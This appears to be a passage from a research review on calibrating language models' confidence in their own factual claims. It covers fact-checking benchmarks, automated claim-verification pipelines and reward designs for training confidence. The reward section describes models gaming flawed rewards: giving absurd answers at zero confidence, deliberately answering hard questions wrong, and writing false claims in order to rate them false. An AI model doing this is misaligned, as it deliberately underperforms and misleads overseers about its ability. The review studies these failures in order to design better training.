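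A cleaner test would use pairs of claims that differ only in whether someone can assess them. Pairs would remove most differences in subject and style, which the comparisons between possible and impossible claims, richer and poorer countries, or different benchmarks cannot do. Researchers could take a LIAR-New claim that names a senator and a bill, and make a second version that says "the senator" and "the bill". The model would give a probability for each version and a separate yes-or-no answer on whether the wording contains enough context. For the vague version, the probability should move toward the share of such claims that are true, and the answer about context should change from yes to no. If the probability is 97% for both versions, the model is filling in the missing details or relying on tone.

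## Do results on benchmark claims carry over to a model's own statements?

FEVER and AVeriTeC include claims regardless of how likely a language model rates them, whereas a model's own answers tend to contain claims it already rates as likely. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a village school having opened in 1893 and 30% to 1897. A benchmark might include a claim with either date, and the model would get credit for assigning 1897 a low probability. But when asked to describe the school, the model will usually write 1893, leaving no claim about 1897 to judge. Its own text therefore contains fewer false claims that it could easily reject, and its confidence in what it has written will cluster near the top of the scale.

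The remaining false claims are mostly ones the model failed to notice, and it may make the same mistake every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models the same 100 trivia questions, then sampled three more answers to each. All three new answers repeated the error on four of the nine questions DeepSeek Flash got wrong, and on two of the eight Claude Sonnet 5 got wrong. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement between samples did, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 compared with 0.77 and 0.79.

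Long answers add another difficulty. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) had three systems write biographies of 183 people. Wikipedia supported 80% of ChatGPT's statements about the people most often mentioned online, but only 16% of those about the people mentioned least. In all three systems, statements near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning, partly because one mistake can lead to others. A benchmark claim stands alone, with no earlier sentence that could mislead the model.

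### When most of the claims are true

A model that mostly says what it finds likely should be right more often than the politicians and social media users quoted in AVeriTeC. In AVeriTeC's original test set, 25.5% of claims are supported and 62.0% are refuted, so about 29% of those with a clear verdict are true. Meyer and colleagues checked 100 claims from biographies that DeepSeek Flash wrote. They found 83 supported and 5 contradicted, so 94% of those with a clear verdict were true.

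By Bayes' rule, the same evidence justifies very different levels of confidence in the two sets. An AVeriTeC claim starts at odds of 25.5/62.0, or 0.41 to 1. Evidence that brings it to 50% brings the odds to 1 to 1, so that evidence must be 1/0.41, or 2.43, times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. A biography claim starts at 83/5, or 16.6 to 1. Multiplying by 2.43 gives 40.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 98%. Other levels of confidence convert in the same way:

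| Justified confidence in an AVeriTeC claim | Justified confidence in a biography claim, on the same evidence |
|---|---|
| 2.4% | 50% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 29% | 94% |
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 99.7% |

A model calibrated on AVeriTeC would be badly underconfident about the biographies it writes if it didn't adjust for the different base rate. Srey and colleagues' method failed in the same way when it assumed the wrong share of true statements. Adjusting for the base rate multiplies every claim's odds by the same number, so the ranking of claims doesn't change. If the base rate were the only difference between a benchmark and a model's own text, AUROC would carry over even though calibration would not.

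The calculation assumes that the two sets differ only in their share of true claims. A given piece of evidence must be as likely to accompany a true claim in one set as in the other, and the same must hold for false claims. "Evidence" here includes anything that affects the model's confidence, such as its memory of the subject or the tone of the claim.

That assumption is doubtful for false claims, since a false AVeriTeC claim is usually a rumor, while a false biography claim is an error that was plausible to the model that wrote it. Suppose some sign of doubt appears with 10% of true claims in either set, 60% of rumors and only 30% of the model's own errors. Based on the rate for rumors, the sign should lower confidence in a biography claim from 94% to 73%, but based on the rate for the model's own errors, confidence should fall only to 85%, because the sign is weaker evidence of those errors.

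The 94% is also uncertain. With 5 false claims out of 88, the true share could be from about 87% to 98%, which would put the converted figure between 94% and 99%. DeepSeek Flash also had an easy task because it had to give only five facts about each person and could choose the safest ones, whereas ChatGPT's biographies in the earlier study averaged 35 facts.

### Splitting, searching and judging

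To test a model's confidence in its own long answers, researchers first need labels for the claims in them. Most studies automate the labeling in three steps. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, a program searches for evidence on each one, and a language model judges whether the evidence supports it.

The approach became popular with FActScore. Min and colleagues had people correct a language model's list of the facts in each biography, and others label each fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported or irrelevant. They then automated the process and got overall scores within about two percentage points of the human ones. A calibration test needs accurate individual labels, which an accurate overall score doesn't guarantee because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out.

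FActScore has no label for claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. In one biography, the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to various charities counted as "not supported" because his Wikipedia page didn't mention it. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims from PerplexityAI that annotators had marked "not supported" and found that a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted only 13.

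SAFE (2024) searches Google instead of Wikipedia and rewrites vague claims so that they make sense on their own. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAFE can make 13 calls to a language model or search engine to check a single claim. *DeepFact* (2026) lists SAFE's possible verdicts as supported, not supported and irrelevant, so a relevant claim that the search doesn't settle has to count as not supported.

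*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) criticized both pipelines for treating everything in an answer as a checkable claim. SAFE turned one sentence about Napoleon's house on St Helena into four overlapping claims, the first being "Longwood House is a place". VeriScore extracts only claims that someone could verify, and human raters preferred its lists to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons.

Trivial claims can hide poor calibration. Suppose a model makes 50 substantial claims with 90% confidence and only 30 (60%) are true, a gap of 30 points. If the splitter adds 150 trivial truths that the model is rightly certain of, the calibration error drops to 7.5 points. Even a good splitter is inconsistent. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

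VeriScore's judge receives up to ten search results and can label a claim supported, contradicted or inconclusive. People labeled 320 claims this way and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because so few were contradicted, Song and colleagues merged the last two groups into "unsupported".

How researchers treat inconclusive claims can greatly change how well calibrated a model appears. If they count these claims as false, 55% of the 320 are true. If they drop them, as Meyer and colleagues did with theirs, 95% of the rest are true. A model that gave every claim a 95% chance of being true would look 40 points overconfident by the first method and perfectly calibrated by the second. The real share of true claims is probably in between. In Factcheck-Bench, about a third of the claims that needed a manual search were false. If the same share of VeriScore's inconclusive claims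 were false, about 83% of the 320 would be true.

It also makes base rates from different studies hard to compare. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026), VeriScore rated as supported 46% of an untrained model's claims in biographies and 75% of its claims on LongFact, which covers a broader set of topics. Some of the gap between that 46% and the 94% for DeepSeek Flash must come from the models and the prompts, but some comes from counting unsettled claims as false.

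EAVer (September 2026) is a current version of the pipeline, for which Zheng and colleagues trained a small model to do every step. The model groups related claims, searches only when a group includes a claim it is not highly confident about, and keeps short notes on what it finds to use when checking later claims. It made about 3 searches per answer, compared with 16 for VeriFastScore (a faster successor to VeriScore) and 107 for SAFE. On a human-labeled test set, it had a macro F1 of 74, while FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore scored between 61 and 65. However, it accepted 36% of the unsupported claims, and it still has only two verdicts. JointCQ (2025) is an exception because it keeps "unverifiable" as a separate verdict.

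| Pipeline | Where it looks | Verdicts | What happens to a claim it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | English Wikipedia | Supported, not supported, irrelevant | Counts as not supported |
| SAFE | Google | Supported, not supported, irrelevant | Counts as not supported |
| VeriScore | Up to ten Google results | Supported, contradicted, inconclusive | Merged with contradicted claims |
| EAVer | Google, for less certain claims | Supported, unsupported | Counts as unsupported |
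| JointCQ | External evidence | Correct, hallucinated, unverifiable | Keeps its own label |

### How often the judge is wrong

Two of the researchers in Amatya and colleagues' study labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. On the claims where the two agreed, VeriScore's rejections were much less reliable than its acceptances, with 65% correct compared with 97%.

As with the uneven label errors in human-made benchmarks, this makes a model look overconfident. VeriScore accepted 35% of the biography claims from the untrained model in the study. If the audit's figures hold for those claims, the share that deserved acceptance was 0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35, or about 57%. A model whose confidence correctly averaged 57% would look 22 points too high. (This is a rough estimate, since the researchers themselves agreed on only 78% of the claims and thought that 24 of the 300 weren't really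 claims.)

The choice of evidence matters about as much. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of claims supported fell by about 20 percentage points, while the model's confidence in them stayed the same.

### When the judge resembles the author

A model and its judge are more likely to share errors when the model wrote the claims. The model's false statements are plausible by its own estimate, and a judge model trained on much the same text may also rate them as plausible. If the judge accepts them, the test won't show the first model's overconfidence.

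Using a judge from another company reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models are more likely to make the same errors if they share a developer or architecture, and also if each is accurate. The best available judge for a strong model may therefore share many of that model's errors.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth, where r is the average correlation:

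n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For ten judges, this is 10/2.89, or about 3.5. Adding more judges can't raise it above 1/r, about 4.8 here. Up to 28% of the study's comparisons between systems showed a significant winner only if the researchers ignored the shared errors.

Evidence from outside the models is the main protection against misconceptions they share. When Zheng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 judge claims from memory, it accepted 69% of the unsupported claims in one test set and 42% in another. Some of those claims may be true even though nobody found evidence for them, but the figures are high enough to show that skipping the search for evidence is risky. EAVer skips it whenever the model is highly confident in a whole group of claims, and so does FaStFact, another recent pipeline, according to *ElementCheck* (2026). This saves money, but shared misconceptions are hardest to detect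 in those claims. EAVer's verdicts on its high-confidence claims were right 85% of the time.

### What happened in 100 biography claims

Meyer and colleagues' biography test is small, but it directly measures a current model's confidence in separate claims that it wrote itself. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 then labeled the claims using each person's Wikipedia article, without seeing the confidences.

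The final labels were 83 supported, 5 contradicted and 12 unsettled. Confidence tended to be lower for contradicted claims (AUROC 0.88), averaging 0.83 compared with 0.92 for supported ones. But a reader who saw "83%" beside a claim would hardly take it as a warning, and one of the five contradicted claims had a confidence of at least 0.90.

Five false claims are too few for a firm conclusion. Each accounts for a fifth of the comparisons used to compute the AUROC, so changing the model's confidence in one of them could move the AUROC by up to 0.2. The 100 claims also come from only 20 biographies, and a model that confuses two people with the same name may get all five claims in a biography wrong together.

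Labeling errors would have changed the result. Sonnet 5 originally marked 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers checked those by hand and changed 15 to supported or unsettled. Under the original labels, between 77% and 80% of the claims with a verdict would have counted as true, depending on how many of the 15 were changed to supported rather than unsettled. DeepSeek Flash's confidence averaged about 91%, so it would have looked more than ten points overconfident. With the corrected labels, it looks about three points underconfident, which could easily be chance.

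Nobody checked the claims that Sonnet 5 had marked as supported. If five of those were false, the share of true claims would drop from 94% to 89% and the number of errors would double. Different companies developed the two models, which makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### Trivia and misconceptions

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) tested six models on ordinary trivia and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions. Its method splits an answer into claims and gives each one a confidence score. With GPT-4o, now an old model, the method's calibration error was 0.006 on the trivia and 0.412 on TruthfulQA.

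Those two figures aren't directly comparable, however, because they rely on different signals. The method can combine how often a claim recurs in repeated answers with the model's own rating of the claim, but the trivia result used only recurrence and the TruthfulQA result used only the rating. With temperature scaling, which was the same for both sets, GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.096 on trivia and 0.118 on TruthfulQA, a much smaller difference.

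Discrimination got much worse even with temperature scaling. GPT-4o's AUROC fell from 0.77 on trivia to 0.41 on TruthfulQA, which is worse than guessing. Its confidence had stopped showing which answers were right, but someone who looked only at the calibration error would conclude that it had carried over quite well.

Abbasli and colleagues attribute the 0.412 to GPT-4o confidently repeating misconceptions, but another of their results makes this doubtful. For their method with GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, they report an error rate, averaged over every level of coverage, of only 0.002. Since the method ranked answers worse than chance, the average could hardly be so low unless nearly all the answers counted as correct. In that case, the 0.412 would mean that confidence in correct answers was far too low. Misconceptions remain a plausible weak point for any confidence score, but this experiment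 is poor evidence for that.

### Larger studies

Earlier tests of long answers used more claims but weaker labels. *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used SAFE to label the facts in answers from five models. GPT-3.5's stated confidence averaged about 96% on each of two sets of questions, but its calibration error was 0.18 on one and 0.09 on the other, so the difference probably reflects how easy the questions were.

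Their measure averages confidence and correctness over each answer before comparing them, which can hide large errors. If a model gives 5% confidence to a true claim and 95% to a false one in the same answer, both averages are 50%, and the answer counts as perfectly calibrated. The measure also multiplies each fact's correctness by its relevance to the question, so a model can be penalized for confidence in a true but irrelevant fact.

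Liu and Wang scored claims individually. Before any training, their model's calibration error was between 0.12 and 0.16 on three sets of prompts. Its AUROC was 0.69 on biographies, 0.59 on LongFact and 0.54 on FactBench. Calibration error was lowest on the biographies, even though fewer than half of those claims were supported. These AUROCs are well below DeepSeek Flash's 0.88, but VeriScore wrongly rejected some claims, which would have lowered them, so the comparison can't show how much better the newer model is.

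The broader tests of 2026 models evaluate one confidence rating per answer rather than one per claim. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 leading models 200 multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Two models had lower (better) Brier scores than the human tester. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on questions that required them to find evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence between 90 and 100 for nearly all its answers, while Claude Fable 5's ratings varied more.

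Neither result can replace a test on long answers. On a multiple-choice question, the model has to consider options that someone else wrote, much as it does with a benchmark claim. *ConfidenceBench* warns that its findings may not apply to long-form writing.

### Do hedges help readers find the errors?

A model's confidence is most useful if it helps readers decide which statements to check. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, where they ranked a model's answers by confidence and rewrote the explanations for the least confident ones to sound uncertain. They tried three measures of confidence, including stated confidence and P(True), and varied the share of explanations they rewrote from none to all. Raters then judged whether each answer was correct.

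The score averaged the raters' accuracy over four groups of answers, so that they couldn't do well just by trusting a model that is usually right. The groups separated correct answers from wrong ones, then split each set by whether a rater had judged the answer correctly without the explanation. Random judgments score 0.5.

The best policy was usually to hedge every answer or none, and the gain over the original explanations was typically less than 0.02. Hedging only some answers should have worked best if confidence had identified the errors. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models often fail to detect their own errors.

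The raters in this experiment were three small language models, not people. In a separate study with 19 students and 40 mathematics answers, the models agreed moderately well with the students (kappa of about 0.5). This agreement is some reason to trust the models as substitutes for human raters on mathematics, but it doesn't show how a person would react to "probably" in a biography.

Outside information did help. The raters' scores on factual questions rose by 0.03 to 0.09 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the claims in three small models' explanations and marked the doubtful ones. The small models couldn't have produced those warnings from their own confidence.

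### The case that benchmark results are good enough

A system that compares claims with evidence should work about as well on a model's text as on a politician's, because whether a source supports a claim doesn't depend on who wrote the claim. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two models' answers to questions from six sets. It compared fact-checking methods, which searched Wikipedia, with methods that used signals from the model that wrote the answer.

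Fact-checking performance varied less between models than P(True) did. Averaged over the six sets, the AUROC of P(True) was 0.45 for answers from Llama 3.1 and 0.67 for answers from Qwen 2.5. For two fact-checking methods that searched using both the question and the answer, the average AUROC differed between models by only 0.06 or 0.07. The labels were better than most because the judge was given the correct answer and supporting evidence. Four students who reviewed the labels agreed with at least 97% of them.

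This supports using benchmarks to evaluate systems that check evidence. It gives weaker support for using them to evaluate a model's confidence from memory, which changed most from one model to the other. Neither approach was always best, and they tended to fail on different answers. When a method of one kind was wrong, a method of the other kind was right 63% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for a second method of the same kind.

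Benchmark results on confidence could still be useful if the base rate were the main difference between benchmark claims and a model's own, because researchers can correct for it without labeling thousands of claims. Suppose they check 200 of the model's claims by hand and find that 94% are true, with a margin of error from about 91% to 97%. A claim that would deserve 50% confidence on AVeriTeC would then deserve between 96% and 99% in the model's own text. This correction is precise enough for most purposes, provided the model's confidence is as informative about its own errors as about other people's.

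Meyer and colleagues' results weakly support that condition. DeepSeek Flash's confidence ranked its biography claims (AUROC 0.88) almost as well as its trivia answers (0.96), and five false biography claims are too few to show a real decline. But the model wrote both the trivia answers and the biographies, so the comparison is better evidence about long answers than about authorship.

To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers could have two models write biographies of the same people, then have each model rate every claim in both sets. Each claim would have a rating from the model that wrote it and one from the other model, both scored against the same label. If the models were well calibrated on each other's claims but overconfident about their own, benchmark results would make a model's confidence in its own writing look more reliable than it is.

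## Should models be trained on these labels, and what would serve better?

A model trained with rewards learns to predict whatever outcome determines them. "Supported" and "refuted" labels are reasonable targets when the evidence settles the claim, but "not enough information" (NEI) labels are poor ones because they don't record whether the claim is true.

### How a reward trains confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* has the model answer a question and state a confidence q in its answer. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

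reward = y − (q − y)²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, then

average reward = p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

= p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the model scores highest by stating the true probability. The remaining term, p², rises with p, so the model also scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The point for a right answer is essential. Without it, an honest model's average reward is −p(1 − p), which is as high for an answer that is certainly wrong as for one that is certainly right. A model could then get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. A small Qwen model trained on the Brier score alone got 0.03% of easy math problems right, compared with 95% for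 the same model trained only on correctness.

Tan and colleagues also tried doubling the weight on the squared error while keeping the point for a right answer. A model that honestly reports its chance p of being right then earns an average reward of p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the model gains by deliberately answering its harder questions wrong. On a set of questions with some of the evidence removed, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. With the original weighting, accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained only to be correct.

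Fact-checking benchmarks fix the wording of each claim, so squared error can safely be the whole reward when a model is trained on their labels. Once the model writes its own claims, it can lower its error by deliberately writing false ones and confidently rating them false.

### What NEI labels would teach

Suppose a model has good reason to be 90% sure when a village school opened, but there is a 60% chance that annotators will find nothing and label the claim NEI. If the trainers enter NEI as 0.5, the confidence that earns most is the average entry:

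0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66

Suppose annotators mark 60% of the claims on a subject "not enough information" (NEI), and are equally likely to do so for true and false claims. If training counts NEI as 0.5, the model learns to give 66% to a claim that deserves 90%, and 34% to a claim that deserves 10%. A test that uses this rule only misjudges a well-informed model, but training on it teaches the model to give probabilities closer to 50% than its knowledge supports. The effect is largest on the subjects that annotators find hardest to look up.

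Liu and Wang did something similar when training a model called CURE to write long answers. They checked the model's claims with VeriScore, then had a language model rewrite the stated confidences to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones.

Trainers could drop the NEI claims instead. The model would then have no direct training on claims with little evidence, and its confidence in them would depend on how well its training on settled claims generalized.

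A third option is to reward the model for giving the correct verdict, with NEI as one of the three possible verdicts. *Veri-R1* (2025) does this and also rewards evidence, but it does not train confidence. A model trained this way should pick the most likely verdict. However, the verdict reward does not teach it to distinguish a verdict that is 51% likely from one that is 99% likely.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

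On a test that gives no credit for "I don't know", even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth making. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this is a main reason models still make things up, since developers choose models and training methods by their scores on such tests. Of ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave no such credit and the tenth gave a little.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument by the same four researchers, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got over three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

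They also argue that scoring is not the only cause. In its first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the data contain no errors. Training a model's confidence on FEVER's labels gives it little practice with facts it saw only once, because FEVER's claims come from about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and so mostly concern subjects that the training data mention many times.

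The proposed remedy is to state the cost of a mistake in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold. The average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, 75% means 3, and 90% means 9. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a slip.)

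Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models of late 2025, using a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's ordinary accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models showed the same pattern. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so answering "I don't know" every time would have scored higher.

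The experiment is good evidence that stated penalties would change which methods developers prefer. It involved no training, and training a model to follow the thresholds has proved harder. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drew a random threshold for each training question, but the model's refusal rate did not change with the threshold in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports a method that does teach models to adjust.

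Tan and colleagues prove that penalty thresholds and Brier-type rewards are closely related. Suppose a model with confidence c is scored at every threshold t from 0 to 1 and answers whenever t is below c. If each score is weighted by 2(1 − t) and the scores are added up, a right answer earns 2c − c² in total and a wrong one loses c², which is exactly the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Under that reward, a 5% guess still earns slightly more than "I don't know" (0.0025 against 0), but only if the model reports its 5% confidence to the reader.

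### What training has achieved

*Beyond Binary Rewards* trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither. Ordinary training for correct answers gave an expected calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier term cut that error to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

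Discrimination improved less, with an AUROC of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.21. A constant confidence of 62%, the model's accuracy, would have given a Brier score of 0.24. On six other sets of questions, the average calibration error was 0.21, much lower than the 0.46 from ordinary training but still high enough to mislead a reader. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

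The Brier term may not be necessary. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined it with rewards for coverage at chosen levels of risk, and found that removing it made little difference or helped.

All of those models gave one confidence per answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained Llama 3 8B to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a long answer. They used a logarithmic reward, which penalizes confident errors more heavily than squared error does. The Brier score fell from 0.108 to 0.057 on subjects drawn from real chatbot conversations, and from 0.209 to 0.085 on biographies, which the training had not included.

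Those figures are not comparable with Brier scores for true-or-false claims, because each sentence got a factuality grade between 0 and 1. A "7" could mean that the sentence is 70% likely to be right, or that about 70% of it is certainly right. In training, a copy of the model graded each sentence by comparing it with web pages on the subject. For the final test, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. Using a different judge partly guards against a model that has only learned to match its own grades, but both judges may share the model's mistakes.

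Liu and Wang first rewarded factual accuracy and calibration together, and about 95% of the model's confidences ended up above 0.9. As the model's claims became more accurate, high confidence was nearly always the safe choice. They then trained the two in separate stages. The first stage taught calibration using pairs of answers that made the same claims with different confidences. The second taught the model to make more accurate claims, without training the confidence numbers.

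This raised the AUROC on the FactBench prompts from 0.54 to 0.67. But the final Brier score on those prompts was 0.195, worse than the 0.13 the model would have scored by always giving 84% confidence, which was its accuracy. On biographies, accuracy rose from 46% to 66%, but the calibration error also rose, from 0.12 to 0.19. The NEI problem may be part of the reason, since the training pushed confidence in inconclusive claims toward 0.5, while VeriScore's usual scoring counts those claims as unsupported.

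| Study | Labels used in training | What the model learned to give |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Binary Rewards* | Question-and-answer pairs; math problems | One confidence per answer |
| Tan and colleagues | Question-and-answer pairs; math problems | One confidence per answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Automatic checks of the model's own sentences | A score for each sentence |
| Liu and Wang | Automatic checks of the model's own claims | A confidence for each claim |
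| *Veri-R1* | Supported, refuted and NEI verdicts | A verdict, with no confidence |

None of the four studies that trained confidence used human fact-checkers' verdicts, so it is not yet known whether FEVER or AVeriTeC labels would work as well as question-and-answer pairs. The mathematics, however, is the same for any outcome that is clearly true or false.

### Other sources of outcomes

Short factual questions are the easiest alternative. Each SimpleQA question has a single brief answer, so grading is simple, and OpenAI estimated that only about 3% of the reference answers were wrong. That error rate is still enough to make a very accurate, well-calibrated model look overconfident. Google's 2025 revision, *SimpleQA Verified*, removed wrong answers and near-duplicates, cutting the set to 1,000 questions. Because the model writes the answers, it is judging errors it made itself, which is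 closer to ordinary use than judging benchmark claims. But every question has a known answer, so the set has no equivalent of NEI claims.

AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess. Its "hallucination rate" takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and gives the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. But the rate doesn't measure calibration, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. The same questions could serve as a calibration target if models also had to state a probability.

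Forecasting questions have outcomes that nobody knows when the model answers, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month. The model can't have memorized the answer, and the right probability is often in the middle of the scale, where fact-checking benchmarks have few usable claims. Igoe and colleagues' gene experiments worked similarly, and training on their yes-or-no results improved a small model's Brier score. However, forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known. A hundred questions about one election may also all depend on the same surprise, so they provide much less information than a hundred independent questions would. Forecasting also relies on judging trends, and a model that does this well could still be overconfident about a date it half remembers.

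Claims that a computer can check, by running a program or verifying a proof, have the most reliable labels, and researchers can generate as many as they like, though someone still has to make sure that each formal statement means what its author intended. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tested whether the benefits of such training carry over to other questions. Training on math problems with the Brier term reduced calibration error on math from 0.26 to 0.10, but the error on five sets of other questions was 0.25. That is about half the error of ordinary training, so some of the benefit carries over, but good calibration on math is still weak evidence of how far to trust the biographies a model writes.

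| Source of labels | Is the outcome clear? | Quality of labels | Unsettled claims | Likeness to a model's own statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking benchmarks | For supported and refuted claims | Fair to good | Included, but without a truth value | Low: other people's claims |
| Short factual questions | Yes | Good | None | Moderate: its own short answers |
| Forecasting questions | Yes, after a wait | Good if the rules are precise | All of them, at first | Low: about the future |
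| Computation and proof | Yes | Very good | Very few | Low, except in math and code |
| Automatic checks of a model's own text | Often | Mixed, with errors the model may share | Included, often counted as false | High |

No row is good on every criterion, so a sensible training set would mix several. Claims with a known truth value but inadequate evidence are the hardest to find. *Beyond Binary Rewards* made such cases easily by hiding paragraphs from questions whose answers it already had. Researchers could do the same with FEVER by taking a claim labeled supported or refuted, removing the sentences that prove or disprove it, and keeping the label. These cases would still differ from natural NEI claims, because someone has written the answer down in a prominent place.

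### A better fact-checking record

Fact-checkers could also record more. The table shows what a fuller record might contain for an invented claim about the village school.

| What the record contains | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The village school opened in 1893 |
| Evidence searched, and when | Wikipedia, the county's website, the school's website and a general web search, on March 3, 2026 |
| Probability that the claim is true | 70%, 80% and 90%, from three checkers working separately |
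| Sufficiency of the evidence | 70% chance that another day's work would move the estimate by ten points or more |
| Sources required | One dated record from the time |
| Independent sources found | One: the school's website, which a local history page copies |
| Later resolution | True: a newspaper from September 1893, found in the county archive on June 10, 2026, reports the opening |

Under FEVER's rules this claim is NEI, since Wikipedia has nothing on it. Suppose a model gives it 90%. With NEI counted as 0.5, the model's squared error is 0.16. After the newspaper turns up, it is 0.01. (Had the newspaper shown that the school opened in 1894, the error would have been 0.81, and only a large number of such claims could show whether 90% was the right figure to give.)

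The list of places searched shows a later reader whether "no evidence" followed a thorough search or a quick one, and the recorded date lets them avoid judging the verdict by later events. Recording both the sources required and the independent sources found distinguishes a claim that takes many sources to check from one that many sources support. In this case, a plain count of sources would be two, which would wrongly suggest that the claimed date had been confirmed.

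The sufficiency rating is separate from the probability, so a checker can say that a claim is probably true but the evidence is thin. The rating can also be tested if it is worded as the chance that further work will move the estimate. If checkers say 70% for a hundred claims and further work moves the estimate for only 30 of them, they are overestimating that chance. A model could give the same two numbers. When it lacked information, it then wouldn't have to choose between answering "not enough information" with 100% confidence and guessing with confidence near 0%, a choice that Tan and colleagues leave open.

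The last entry is the most valuable because it turns an NEI label into an outcome that a scoring rule can use. Researchers should choose at random which NEI claims to pursue, since the claims that happen to get settled may be unusually easy ones. They should also report the claims they could not settle. If they pursue 200 claims and find that 110 are true and 60 are false, with 30 still open, then between 55% and 70% of the claims are true. A model whose confidence in the 200 claims averages 85% is therefore overconfident, even if all 30 open claims turn out to be true.

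### Cost, and the risk of imitation

A record like this takes a lot of time to produce. If three checkers spend ten minutes each on a claim, 1,000 claims take 500 hours. If 200 of those claims are unsettled and each needs another four hours, the total rises to 1,300 hours. Spending three minutes on each of FEVER's 185,445 claims would take about 9,300 hours, enough time to produce the fuller record for roughly 7,000 claims.

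For testing, 7,000 good records are probably more useful than 185,445 quick labels. Splitting them into ten groups by confidence gives 700 claims per group, enough to measure the share of true claims in each to within about three percentage points. They would be a small training set, though, since *Beyond Binary Rewards* used 20,000 questions. It makes more sense to train on larger, cheaper sets with clear outcomes and keep the careful records for testing. AI agents could do much of the searching at low cost, but people would have to check a random sample, including claims on which the agents and the model agree.

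If records were cheaper, developers would also be tempted to train models directly on the checkers' probabilities, much as some researchers train on soft labels. A model would then earn the highest reward by matching the checkers. In the school example, a model that had read the 1893 newspaper would be penalized for being more confident than three people who hadn't.

Training only on resolved outcomes avoids most of this, but people also decide when a claim counts as resolved. Researchers can check for imitation by taking claims on which later evidence overturned the checkers' view and testing whether training moved the model's confidence toward that view. The confidence alone proves little, because a model with the same evidence as the checkers would reasonably have made the same mistake. Researchers can also compare the model's Brier score with that of the checkers' average on all the resolved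 claims. A model that has only learned to reproduce the average can at best match its score, so a model that does better must have information the checkers lacked.
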